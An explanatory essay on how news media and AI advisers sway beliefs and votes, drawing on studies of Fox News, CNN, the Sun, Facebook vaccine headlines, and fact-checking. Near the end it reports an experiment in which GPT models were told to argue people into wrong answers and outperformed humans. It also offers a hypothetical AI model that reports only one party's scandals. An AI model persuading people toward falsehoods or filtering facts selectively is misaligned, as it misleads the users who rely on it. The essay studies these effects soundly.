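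*From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to elections from 2000 to 2020. According to the economics blog post *The impact of Fox News on American democracy* (2025), it found that a channel position better by one standard deviation added 0.32 points to the Republican vote in the 2008 presidential election and more than half a point in recent Senate elections. But it found minimal effects in 2000 and 2004, which is hard to reconcile with a simulated effect of 3.59 points in 2004. The blog post also notes that the study had matching viewing data for only four years, so most of its results show the effect of a better channel number rather than of watching Fox. The 2008 result isn't independent confirmation either, because it relies on the same accident of channel numbering.

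The studies are more convincing on the direction of Fox's influence than on its size, and they disagree about whom it affected. Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Ladd, whose 2014 study Gelman cites, found that access to Fox in 2000 increased support for Bush only among Republicans and people who leaned towards neither party. This is consistent with the larger effect in Democratic areas if most of the people Fox influenced there were not Democrats. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, by contrast, watching a few more minutes of Fox in 2008 moved a typical Democrat about twice as far as a typical Republican.

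News outlets may sway votes more easily within a party than between parties. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, used Fox News's cable channel positions to study its effect on the Tea Party, a conservative movement that challenged established Republicans from 2009. Fox had no noticeable effect on the size of the movement's early rallies, but later in the 2009–2010 election cycle it increased Tea Party candidates' fundraising and their vote shares in primaries. This fits the finding that campaigns persuade more people when all the candidates have the same party label.

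A channel can also lose influence by becoming more slanted. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that in 2008, a more centrist Fox would have gained 35 minutes of weekly viewing per person, up from about 60. They also estimate that Fox was slightly to the right of the position that would have won the Republicans the most votes. Moving further right would have made it more persuasive to the liberals who kept watching, but too many would have stopped.

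### Russia and Britain

Effects can be much larger where people have fewer sources of news and weaker party loyalties. In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without a signal. After the study adjusted for other differences between the areas, access to the signal depended largely on chance. NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, increased the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

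The government party was only a few months old, so few voters could have had a lasting attachment to it. NTV also contradicted what people heard on the state channels, whereas an American without Fox could still hear Republican arguments elsewhere. NTV was independent of the government but favoured the opposition, so its effect can't show whether voters responded to more truthful news or to slant in the other direction.

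In Britain, several newspapers changed sides before the 1997 general election. The best known was the *Sun*, a tabloid that switched from the Conservatives to Labour. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz used a survey that had followed the same people since 1992. They compared those papers' readers with similar people who didn't read them, and estimated that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote Labour.

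This design avoids much of the self-selection problem, because the readers had chosen their paper while it supported other parties or none. But the papers may have switched because their readers were already turning to Labour. Ladd and Lenz reduced that risk by matching people on their earlier votes and opinions, although matching can't remove differences that the survey didn't measure.

The *Sun* is also a rare case of an outlet that clearly lost influence because of its errors. In April 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Four days later, under the headline "The Truth", the *Sun* falsely accused Liverpool fans of robbing the victims and attacking the police. People across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, boycotted the paper for decades.

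Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof used the boycott to study opinion about the European Union, which the *Sun* campaigned against for years. They compared changes in attitudes on Merseyside with changes elsewhere in England, and found that the boycott made people on Merseyside more favourable to the EU. The effect came mainly from working-class voters, who had been the most likely to read the *Sun*, and from people who grew up during the boycott.

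The boycott worked by reducing the paper's audience. It doesn't show that people who kept reading the *Sun* became more sceptical of it. The boycott also took an unusual kind of error to cause, because the story accused readers' own neighbours of terrible crimes and many readers had relatives who witnessed the events. Readers of a misleading article about EU regulations had no such reason to notice the error or care about it.

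### A change of home page

Most of these studies compare places, so they can't show what each person watched or read. Andrew Guess, Pablo Barberá and colleagues tracked individuals in an experiment with 1,037 Americans during the 2018 midterm campaign. They paid some participants to make Fox News their browser's home page and follow it on social media, and others to do the same with HuffPost, a left-leaning site. Software recorded about 19 million web visits.

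Participants visited the assigned site more for at least eight weeks, and for a short time they knew more about recent events. But Guess and his colleagues found little evidence that either site changed political opinions or feelings about the parties. The one lasting effect was that both groups trusted mainstream media less, up to a year later.

This result shows that adding a partisan source to somebody's existing news won't necessarily change their politics within a few months. It doesn't refute the studies of Fox on television. A home page is easy to ignore, and a few extra articles during one campaign are a much smaller change than several years with a new channel. With about a thousand participants, the experiment also couldn't have detected a shift as small as the 0.4 points in the first Fox study.

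### Websites that publish false news

Fox News, NTV and the *Sun* all publish a lot of accurate news. Sites that specialise in false or dubious stories seem to be a more direct test of whether inaccurate sources have influence, so it matters how many people read them.

Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler combined a survey with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from the weeks around the 2016 presidential election. They estimated that 44% of adults visited at least one untrustworthy site, but such sites supplied only about 6% of the articles people read from news sites covering serious topics. The 20% of Americans with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits to these untrustworthy sites. Most of the audience for false stories favouring Donald Trump was therefore likely to vote for him anyway.

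That concentration limits how many votes such sites could move. If 20 of every 1,000 readers were undecided and a false story persuaded 10% of them, it would gain only 2 votes. But the browsing records don't include headlines that people saw on Facebook without clicking, so they may understate how many people came across the claims.

Michele Cantarella, Nicolò Fraccaroli and Roberto Volpe studied whether false news affected votes in Trentino-South Tyrol, a region of northern Italy with both Italian and German speakers. Most false news about Italian politics was in Italian, so German speakers saw less of it. They compared how support for populist parties changed between the 2013 and 2018 elections in towns with different shares of each language group. They found that false news helped the populists but could not explain most of the growth in their support.

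Language is an imperfect substitute for random assignment because German speakers also watch different television, have their own regional party and may have reacted differently to events between the two elections. Comparing changes over time removes only the differences between the groups that stayed constant. The study is better evidence against the idea that false news caused the populist surge than for any exact number of votes.

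### Separating inaccuracy from slant

Even if all these estimates were exactly right, they wouldn't show whether inaccuracy increased or reduced an outlet's influence. When Fox News arrived in a town, it brought false claims, true claims, Republican slant and more hours of political news at once. DellaVigna and Kaplan say they can't even tell whether Fox moved votes through the wording of its stories or through its choice of topics that favoured Republicans, such as national security. Studies that use channel numbers or NTV's signal measure a similar mixture. Studies of false-news sites have the same problem, because the sites' stories usually favour one side as well as being untrue.

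The evidence from British newspapers comes closest to isolating the effect of slant. If the *Sun* was about as accurate after it switched to Labour as before, then its change of side caused the effect on votes. Isolating the effect of inaccuracy requires two sources that have the same slant and similar audiences but differ in accuracy.

In *Opinions as Facts*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022) found something close to this within Fox News. *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity* were the two most popular opinion programmes on American cable, and Fox broadcast them one after the other. They covered similar topics in similar ways in 2019, according to an analysis of their transcripts, but their coverage of COVID-19 differed in early 2020. Carlson warned about the virus from late January and blamed China for it. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and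 accused Democrats of using it against President Trump. By mid-March the two programmes' coverage had converged.

Both versions suited a conservative audience, but Carlson's was more accurate overall on whether the virus was a serious threat to Americans. His individual claims weren't necessarily more accurate in general, and he later interviewed a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon.

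The programmes could mislead viewers only if viewers took them as a source of fact. Fox had successfully argued in a defamation case that viewers should know from the tone of a leading presenter's show that he was not "stating actual facts". To test whether viewers see such shows that way, Bursztyn and colleagues asked regular viewers of Fox and MSNBC to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases, and offered a prize for getting close. Each person could first watch one clip from their preferred network, and 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose opinion programmes over straight news. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

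In an April 2020 survey, the researchers asked 1,045 Republican Fox viewers aged 55 or over when they had started taking precautions such as washing their hands more often or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers had started four or five days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's three or four days earlier. By 1 March, Carlson's viewers were 11.7 percentage points more likely than other Fox viewers to have changed their behaviour, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely. Carlson's true warning and Hannity's false reassurance were therefore associated with shifts of almost the same size.

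More cautious people may have preferred Carlson, so the researchers also looked at deaths across American counties. A one-standard-deviation increase in Hannity's audience relative to Carlson's was associated with 4% more COVID-19 deaths by 28 March and 9% more by 11 April, after controlling for many other differences between counties.

Bursztyn and his colleagues then looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with people's opinion of either presenter. In some places, more people happen to have the television on during Hannity's hour, and where Fox is also popular, more of them watch him. Using only the differences in viewing that this combination predicted, they estimated 26% more deaths by 28 March and 38% more by 4 April. These estimates are several times larger than those from the simple comparison and much less precise, so they support little confidence in the exact percentages.

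The timing is more persuasive evidence. The difference in cases grew in early March, peaked in the middle of the month and then declined, following the gap between the two programmes with a delay. Deaths followed later still. If Hannity's counties had been less healthy or less careful all along, there would be no obvious reason for the difference to shrink once he began taking the virus seriously.

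This is evidence that an inaccurate programme can influence its audience about as much as a more accurate one with a similar slant. The effect may not be as large in elections. In February 2020 most people knew very little about the virus and had no settled opinion for a presenter to overcome, whereas most of Hannity's viewers already knew which party they would vote for in November.

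## Can a source mislead without saying anything false?

Sean Hannity misled his viewers about COVID-19 for most of February 2020 by hardly mentioning it, and a fact-checker can't mark silence as false. A true story can also mislead by leaving something out. The most popular story on Facebook in the run-up to that year's presidential election was about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them votes for Donald Trump. Jennifer Allen, who led the Facebook vaccine study, told Penn Engineering that the story was real but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump. The headline could pass a fact-check and still make readers think someone was destroying Trump votes on a large scale.

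### Choosing the subject

In 1968 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most in that year's presidential election. They also measured how much coverage each issue received in the newspapers, magazines and television news available there. The voters' priorities and the coverage had a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw called this agenda-setting.

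The correlation would be just as high if editors were following voters' interests, or if the Vietnam War and the year's riots had alarmed editors and voters alike. The correlation also describes voters as a group, not individually. Suppose the local papers gave 60% of their coverage to the war and 40% to crime. A town where 60 voters cared only about the war and 40 only about crime would match the papers exactly, though no single voter had the papers' mix of priorities.

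Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder dealt with the first problem in the early 1980s by editing the news themselves. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch a recorded network newscast every day for most of a week. They had secretly added stories about weaknesses in America's defences to some viewers' newscasts. Those viewers ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems at the start and second at the end. The added stories were real news reports, so the choice of stories alone caused the change.

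Iyengar and Kinder also found evidence of priming. People who had seen stories about defence relied more on their view of the president's record on defence when they judged his performance overall. Suppose a viewer gives the president 40 out of 100 on the economy and 70 on defence. If the economy counts for three-quarters of her overall judgement and defence for a quarter, she gives him 47.5 overall. If a week of defence stories makes the two issues count equally, she gives him 55, even though she hasn't changed her mind about his record on either.

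Priming is harder to prove than agenda-setting, because researchers infer how much weight people give an issue from how closely their rating of the president on that issue matches their overall rating of him. Someone who already likes the president may hear a lot about defence and decide that he must be good at that too. Her two ratings will then match more closely, but only because her overall opinion of him shaped her opinion of his defence record. These experiments also had only a few dozen participants each, and the participants could not skip the stories.

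In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) ran a similar test nationwide. Over nearly five years they recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which week the articles would appear. Because the timing was random, the results can't be due to editors following the public's interests.

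Across 35 experiments, publishing about three extra articles raised the number of Twitter posts about the entire policy area by 19.4% on the first day. Over the week, people wrote about 13,000 additional posts, or 62.7% of a normal day's total and roughly 10% of a normal week's. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The balance of opinion in the posts also shifted 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position.

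That is the strongest evidence that news coverage affects what people discuss, but it doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. People who already agreed with the articles may have had a new reason to say so. King and his colleagues didn't ask whether anyone had come to think the issues were more important, which is what agenda-setting strictly means. They also tended to choose quiet weeks, when a few articles face less competition. Larger outlets may have larger effects, though. After a surprise *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day, although this was one case, without random assignment.

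### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Selection can also change which facts people know. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with regular viewers of Fox News. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN, then recruited 763 people who were willing to watch CNN for money. The recruits were 92% Republican and reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week.

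Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of the 763 people in their study and offered them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020. The other 459 received no such offer. To check that people were watching, the researchers quizzed them about the programmes. They report in an interview, Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that participants answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

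CNN and Fox covered very different news that month. *Over 700 Fox News viewers were paid to watch CNN* (Taylor, 2022) gives word counts from the transcripts. CNN devoted more than 21,000 words to Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, compared with 2,086 on Fox. CNN also devoted 10,251 words to how serious the disease was, compared with 709 on Fox. Fox devoted 15,003 words to the harm done by racial protests and "extreme racial ideologies", compared with 1,712 on CNN.

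After a month, the two groups of viewers disagreed about several things:

| Belief or attitude | Paid group compared with the others |
|---|---|
| If Biden wins, Black Lives Matter activists will shoot many more police officers | 13 points less likely to agree |
| Containing violent protesters is more important for the president than the coronavirus | 11 points less likely to agree |
| Biden's supporters are happy when police officers get shot | 10 points less likely to agree |
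| Biden would end police funding | 6 points less likely to agree |
| Other countries have controlled the pandemic better than the United States | 6 points more likely to agree |
| People suffer from long COVID | 5 points more likely to agree |
| Support for voting by mail | 7 points higher |

The paid group also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", a scale on which people say how warmly they feel about a politician. But the researchers found no effect on how people voted in November. Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that participants didn't change their party loyalty either, or their attitudes to race, climate change and policing. Wonkette's *New Study* adds that they liked Biden no better. A month of CNN therefore changed these viewers' beliefs about current events much more than their political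 identity.

Broockman and Kalla attribute part of the change to partisan coverage filtering, in which an outlet reports facts that help its own side and leaves out those that hurt it. Unlike agenda-setting, it can happen within a single issue. Two channels could each spend an hour on the pandemic, one reporting only the government's successes and the other only its failures. Their viewers would agree that the pandemic was important but disagree about how the government had handled it.

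CNN filtered its coverage too. In September 2020 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed the Abraham Accords, agreeing to establish normal relations with Israel. The Trump administration had helped arrange the agreements. Fox covered them about 15 times as much as CNN did, and checking CNN's statements for accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

Viewers can reach a false conclusion from a source that never states it. Biden opposed cutting police funding. Orlando Weekly's *Foxhole* explains that Fox never explicitly said he supported it but strongly implied that he did, and people who kept watching Fox were more likely to believe he did. Counting Fox's false statements about Biden's policy would miss what Fox implied.

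Viewers could protect themselves from filtering if they knew how much a channel left out. Suppose a president makes ten serious mistakes and a friendly channel reports two of them. A viewer who thinks the channel reports 80% of such mistakes will estimate two or three, while one who knows it reports only 20% will correctly estimate ten. Broockman and Kalla's participants seem to have started with too much confidence in Fox. After watching CNN, they agreed less, by 0.2 standard deviations, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Their opinion of CNN didn't improve, so they learned from a channel they still disliked.

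The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from filtering alone. Participants who watched more CNN also watched less Fox, so they missed some false claims as well as some one-sided selections of true ones. For example, Fox viewers heard a lot about fraud in postal voting, and some of that coverage may have been false. The evidence for filtering is strongest on topics like the severity of COVID-19, where the transcripts show a large gap in coverage and viewers' knowledge differs in the same direction.

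The quizzes may also have made people pay unusually close attention to CNN, as Broockman and Kalla acknowledge. But closer attention to CNN can't easily explain why the paid group became less likely to believe things that Fox was emphasising. Other features of the study could have made the measured effect too small. As Truth or Fiction notes, the researchers never told participants to stop watching Fox, and some could have recorded its programmes to watch later. The results apply only to people who would accept money to watch a channel they dislike, and other Fox viewers may be harder to persuade.

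When the payments ended, most participants went back to Fox. The researchers surveyed 727 of them again in late November. Kalla told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, but that many of the effects seemed to have disappeared. So a single month of different news probably has little lasting effect. But regular viewers get filtered news every evening, so a belief they form from it can influence what they think on polling day even if it would fade once they stopped watching.

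### Effect per view multiplied by views

Allen, Watts and Rand based their 46-to-1 ratio between the total effects of unflagged and flagged vaccine posts on 13,206 links that American Facebook users saw in the first three months of 2021. The researchers estimated how much each link discouraged people from getting vaccinated, multiplied that by the number of people who saw it, and added up the results:

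total effect = (effect per view × views) for link 1 + (effect per view × views) for link 2 + … and so on for all 13,206 links

Facebook could supply the number of views. To estimate the effects, the researchers showed survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, then asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) reports a total of 18,725 participants. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The reliable predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. The researchers used this pattern, along with further ratings and language-processing software, to predict the effects of the links they hadn't tested.

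MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the links received 2.7 billion views. Flagged falsehoods received 0.3% of these, or about 8 million. One *Chicago Tribune* headline received 54.9 million. It said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine and that the authorities were investigating. Even if the flagged falsehoods were three times as persuasive per view, the *Tribune* headline would still have had more than twice their combined effect.

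The body of the article said that nobody yet knew why the doctor had died, but most people who see a headline on social media never open the article. The headline also left out how many vaccinated people would have died anyway. Suppose one in every 1,000 people in an age group dies each year. If 10 million of them receive a harmless injection, about 380 will die within the next two weeks. A newspaper could report each of those deaths accurately and still convince its readers that the injection was dangerous.

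Allen and her colleagues estimated that, across all the links, unflagged content reduced users' intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points, 46 times the effect of flagged falsehoods (about 0.05 points). They also roughly estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they hadn't seen the unflagged content. A drop of 2.3 points among 233 million users would be 5.4 million people, so the researchers in effect assumed that only a little over half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations.

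These results depend on several assumptions. Survey participants were asked to look at a headline, whereas a Facebook user may scroll past it in a second. If this weakens every headline equally, the total effect shrinks but the ratio of 46 to 1 stays the same. If an outrageous falsehood holds people's attention better than an ordinary news story, the real ratio is smaller. Multiplying by views also counts the tenth alarming headline a person sees as heavily as the first, which probably exaggerates the effect of the most widely seen material.

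The calculation also assumes that people who saw a link on Facebook would respond like the people in the survey. If flagged falsehoods mainly reached users who had already decided against the vaccine, they probably discouraged few people, and the true ratio could be higher than 46. The predictions could also be wrong for kinds of stories that were rare among the 130 tested headlines.

More importantly, the ratio compares flagged with unflagged content, which isn't the same as comparing false with true content, because fact-checkers can't check everything. Links from websites with a poor reputation for accuracy received 5.1% of all views, 17 times as many as the flagged links, and some of those stories were probably false too. The *Tribune* headline shows that accurate reporting can have a very large effect, but we can't tell from the study exactly how much of the total came from accurate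 stories.

Fact-checking may be part of the reason flagged falsehoods had a small effect. Facebook showed posts to fewer people after fact-checkers rated them false, so the falsehoods might have reached a much larger audience without those checks.

### When opposing frames cancel out

One-sided emphasis has less influence when people also hear the other side, as Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed in experiments published in 2007. In one experiment, about a proposal to limit a city's growth, participants read an argument about preserving open space, an argument about the economic costs, both, or neither. Each argument on its own moved opinion in the expected direction. When people read two opposing arguments of similar strength, opinion stayed close to that of people who had read neither.

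A weak argument didn't cancel a strong one, even when people read the weak one repeatedly. Competition between arguments therefore protects people only if each side has a strong argument and both reach the same person. Broockman and Kalla's participants had chosen to get most of their political news from one channel, and on many subjects they heard the other side only when someone paid them to.

When opposing arguments cancel out, people also return to the opinion they would have held without hearing either, which may be wrong. Suppose most people believe that crime is rising when it is falling. One politician blames the rise on lenient judges and another blames it on poverty. Voters who hear both may not change their minds about judges or poverty, but they will still believe that crime is rising, because neither politician has corrected them.

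### What a count of false claims misses

If the Facebook estimates are right, removing every flagged falsehood would have prevented only about 2% (1 part in 47) of the combined harm from flagged and unflagged links. A regulator who judged Facebook by the number of flagged falsehoods would have seen a nearly complete success. That number doesn't account for how many people viewed the links or what they concluded.

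Counting false statements can also encourage outlets to mislead in other ways. An outlet that loses points for saying that Biden will cut police funding can instead run a week of stories about other Democrats who want to cut it, and let viewers conclude that he will too. An AI assistant that described one party's scandals accurately and never mentioned the other's would also get a perfect score.

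In MIT Sloan, Rand advises headline writers to ask whether a headline is likely to cause inaccurate perceptions, as well as whether it is false. Researchers can test this directly by showing a source's output to randomly chosen people, then quizzing them and a comparison group on the facts. For the Harwick burglary story, they could ask whether there were more or fewer break-ins than in previous Junes. But the choice of questions can bias the result. A quiz only about Trump's handling of COVID-19 would favour CNN viewers, just as one only about the Abraham Accords would favour Fox viewers, so a fair test needs questions on facts that are awkward for each side.

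## Why do people keep trusting sources that are often wrong?

A source can lose influence because of its errors only if its audience finds out about them and blames the source. Both happened on Merseyside in 1989, because many of the *Sun*'s readers there knew people who had been at Hillsborough. But someone who reads that dark streets caused a crime wave in Harwick, or asks an AI assistant whether a tax cut will pay for itself, will probably never find out whether what they were told was right.

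### The same article under two names

A bad reputation does make a source less persuasive, at least at first. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students identical articles on four subjects, changing only the author or publication named at the end. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% trusted. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers had asked for the students' opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey.

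The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly after reading trusted sources and 82% after distrusted ones. But the trusted sources changed more opinions. The share of students who moved towards the article's position, minus the share who moved away from it, was 23% when the article carried a trusted name and 7% when it carried a distrusted one.

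Four weeks later, the net shift had fallen to about 12% for trusted sources and risen to 14% for distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. Among students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, the share who could name it fell from 93% to 55%.

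Only 61 students attended all three sessions, and the results varied by subject. A film gossip columnist whom few students trusted changed slightly more opinions about the future of cinemas than *Fortune* magazine did. The study also had no group who read the articles without a named source, so it can't show whether naming *Pravda* reduced an article's influence or naming Oppenheimer increased it.

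Later research has repeatedly found that people rely more on sources they consider credible. The sleeper effect has been much less dependable. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called it "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and reported 16 experiments on when it occurs. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, by Kumkale and Albarracín, pooled the available studies and found the effect mainly when both the arguments and the reason for distrust made a strong first impression. It was also stronger when people learned the reason for distrust after the message. A reader who is impressed by an article and then notices that it came from *Pravda* may therefore find it more persuasive as time passes, but the research doesn't show that distrust generally wears off.

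Hovland and Weiss's students already had an opinion of *Pravda* when the experiment began, and they did not catch it in an error during the experiment. To know whether errors damage credibility, we also need to know how people form such opinions.

### Why agreement can look like accuracy

Someone who can't check a report may judge the source by whether the report sounds right. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, built a mathematical model in which this is rational. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks that very unlikely should suspect that the newspaper is careless, because careless newspapers print unlikely claims more often.

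The numbers in this example are invented. A woman in Harwick is 75% sure that burglary is rising. She thinks her local paper is equally likely to be careful or ordinary. A careful paper always gets the trend right, while an ordinary one gets it right 80% of the time. We assume for now that an ordinary paper prints what it finds.

In 100 situations like this one, she would expect a careful paper to report a fall 25 times and an ordinary paper to report one 35 times (20 real falls and 15 rises that it got wrong). So if her paper reports a fall, the probability that it is careful drops from 50% to 25 / (25 + 35), or 42%. If it reports a rise, the probability goes up to 75 / (75 + 65), or 54%.

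Official figures might later show which papers were right. The probability that a paper is careful would then be 25 / (25 + 20), or 56%, if it correctly reported a fall. That probability would drop to zero if the paper got the trend wrong, because a careful paper in this model never makes a mistake.

| The paper reports | Her trust if she never learns the truth | If figures later show a rise | If figures later show a fall |
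|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary is rising | 54% | 56% | 0% |
| Burglary is falling | 42% | 0% | 56% |

If burglary is really falling and no figures appear, the woman comes to have more trust in the paper that got it wrong and less in the paper that got it right. This happens even though she is willing to change her mind. Of the 60 reports of a fall that she would expect, 45 are correct, so reading one changes her mind and leaves her 75% sure that burglary is falling, even though she now trusts the paper less.

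This gives the editor of an ordinary paper a reason to mislead readers. Suppose the paper's evidence shows a fall, and the editor is 80% confident in it. If readers will never learn the truth, reporting a rise earns 54% trust and reporting a fall earns 42%. If they are certain to learn it, reporting a fall earns 44% on average (80% of 56%) and reporting a rise earns 11% (20% of 56%). An editor who wants as much trust as possible will misreport if the chance that readers learn the truth is below about 26%.

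Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider the case where readers expect editors to behave this way. With no feedback, an ordinary newspaper would report a rise in 10 of the 35 cases where it had found a fall. It would then report a rise 75% of the time, as often as a careful newspaper, so readers couldn't tell the two apart by what they print.

These readers want only the truth but get slanted news anyway, unlike the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, who enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Competition can help readers who want the truth, because a rival newspaper may expose the error.

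Their evidence includes sports columnists, who don't unduly favour the local team when predicting results. Readers find out within days whether those predictions were right. In a survey, nearly 30% of American conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with under 15% of liberals, and the pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. This split fits the model, but it would also appear if people simply liked news that matched their views. The model probably also exaggerates how much being caught in an error hurts a news outlet, because real readers know that even careful newspapers sometimes make mistakes.

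### AI advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reported four experiments on how people respond to an AI adviser's record. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size.

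Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. They used GPT-4.5 and, in the fourth experiment, GPT-5, both older than today's leading models. Depending on the group, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

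In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the adviser's answer if it had always been right in the first four, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had never been right. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made almost no difference to how many switched (90%, 88% and 89%).

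The students were unsure about these final questions, with an average confidence of just over 20%, so they were easy to persuade. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. Each student's final question was one they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly chose who received feedback, and they gave some students a one-line hint containing the AI's answer instead of a conversation.

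| Adviser's record in the first four rounds | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed the good adviser about three times as often as the bad one. Without it, they followed the bad adviser slightly more often, though that difference could easily be due to chance. After seeing the good adviser proved right four times, 67% of students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. People learned from feedback which adviser had been reliable, but it also made them easier to mislead when a reliable adviser was wrong.

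Some people followed an adviser they knew was bad. Students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% accepted its final answer. They thought it was about equally likely that the adviser was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. Participants were adults recruited online, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five rounds, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the final round, the AI persuaded people 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right in half the cases. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

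Human advisers may have gained little from being right because they often explained the right answer badly. One argued for a true claim by saying that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People also trusted the AI more from the start. Among people who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, 83% of those advised by the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human. The AI lost that trust only when feedback exposed its errors.

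Speakers might still be more persuasive when they argue for something true, an effect researchers call the truth advantage. To measure it, Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments in which the truth of the AI's answer was unrelated to its record. Among people who disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 81% when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were already confident. The researchers estimate it at about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% confident and 17 points for someone who is 90% confident. People who are unsure of an answer may not know enough to spot a bad argument against it, and they are also the most likely to ask for advice. The advantage didn't appear with one-line hints, which contain no argument to find fault with. In the fourth experiment, the AI was much better than human advisers at defending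 false answers, succeeding 63% of the time compared with 33% for humans. With true answers, the AI succeeded 78% of the time and humans 65%.

These experiments probably exaggerate how easily an AI could change political opinions. Few people have strong feelings about billiard balls, and the participants earned nothing extra for being right. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, and the researchers measured their answers immediately. In most other persuasion experiments, including those on political issues, an AI moves people by only 5 to 15 points. But the results on feedback may be too optimistic for politics, where nobody shows people the correct answer after each conversation.

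### What fact-checks change

Fact-checkers try to supply the missing feedback. *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 2,480 voters during the 2017 French presidential election. The researchers assigned voters at random to groups. One group read misleading statements by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, about the European refugee crisis, another read official facts on the same subject, and a third read both.

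Le Pen's statements were highly persuasive. Voters who also read the facts knew more about refugees, but they drew the same conclusions about policy and supported her as much as voters who read only her statements. Reading only the facts didn't reduce support for her either.

Barrera and colleagues found signs that part of the effect came from making immigration more prominent in voters' minds, a form of priming. For example, a voter might prefer Le Pen on immigration and her opponent on the economy. Reading a correction of Le Pen's refugee figures improves this voter's knowledge, but they also spend several more minutes thinking about the issue on which they prefer Le Pen.

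Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, found much the same in the United States. They tested fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made in a convention speech and a general election debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how they felt about him. *Reason* magazine quotes the researchers acknowledging two limits: they hadn't tested a fact-check of Hillary Clinton, and Trump was so well known for exaggerating that his supporters may have already decided not to mind.

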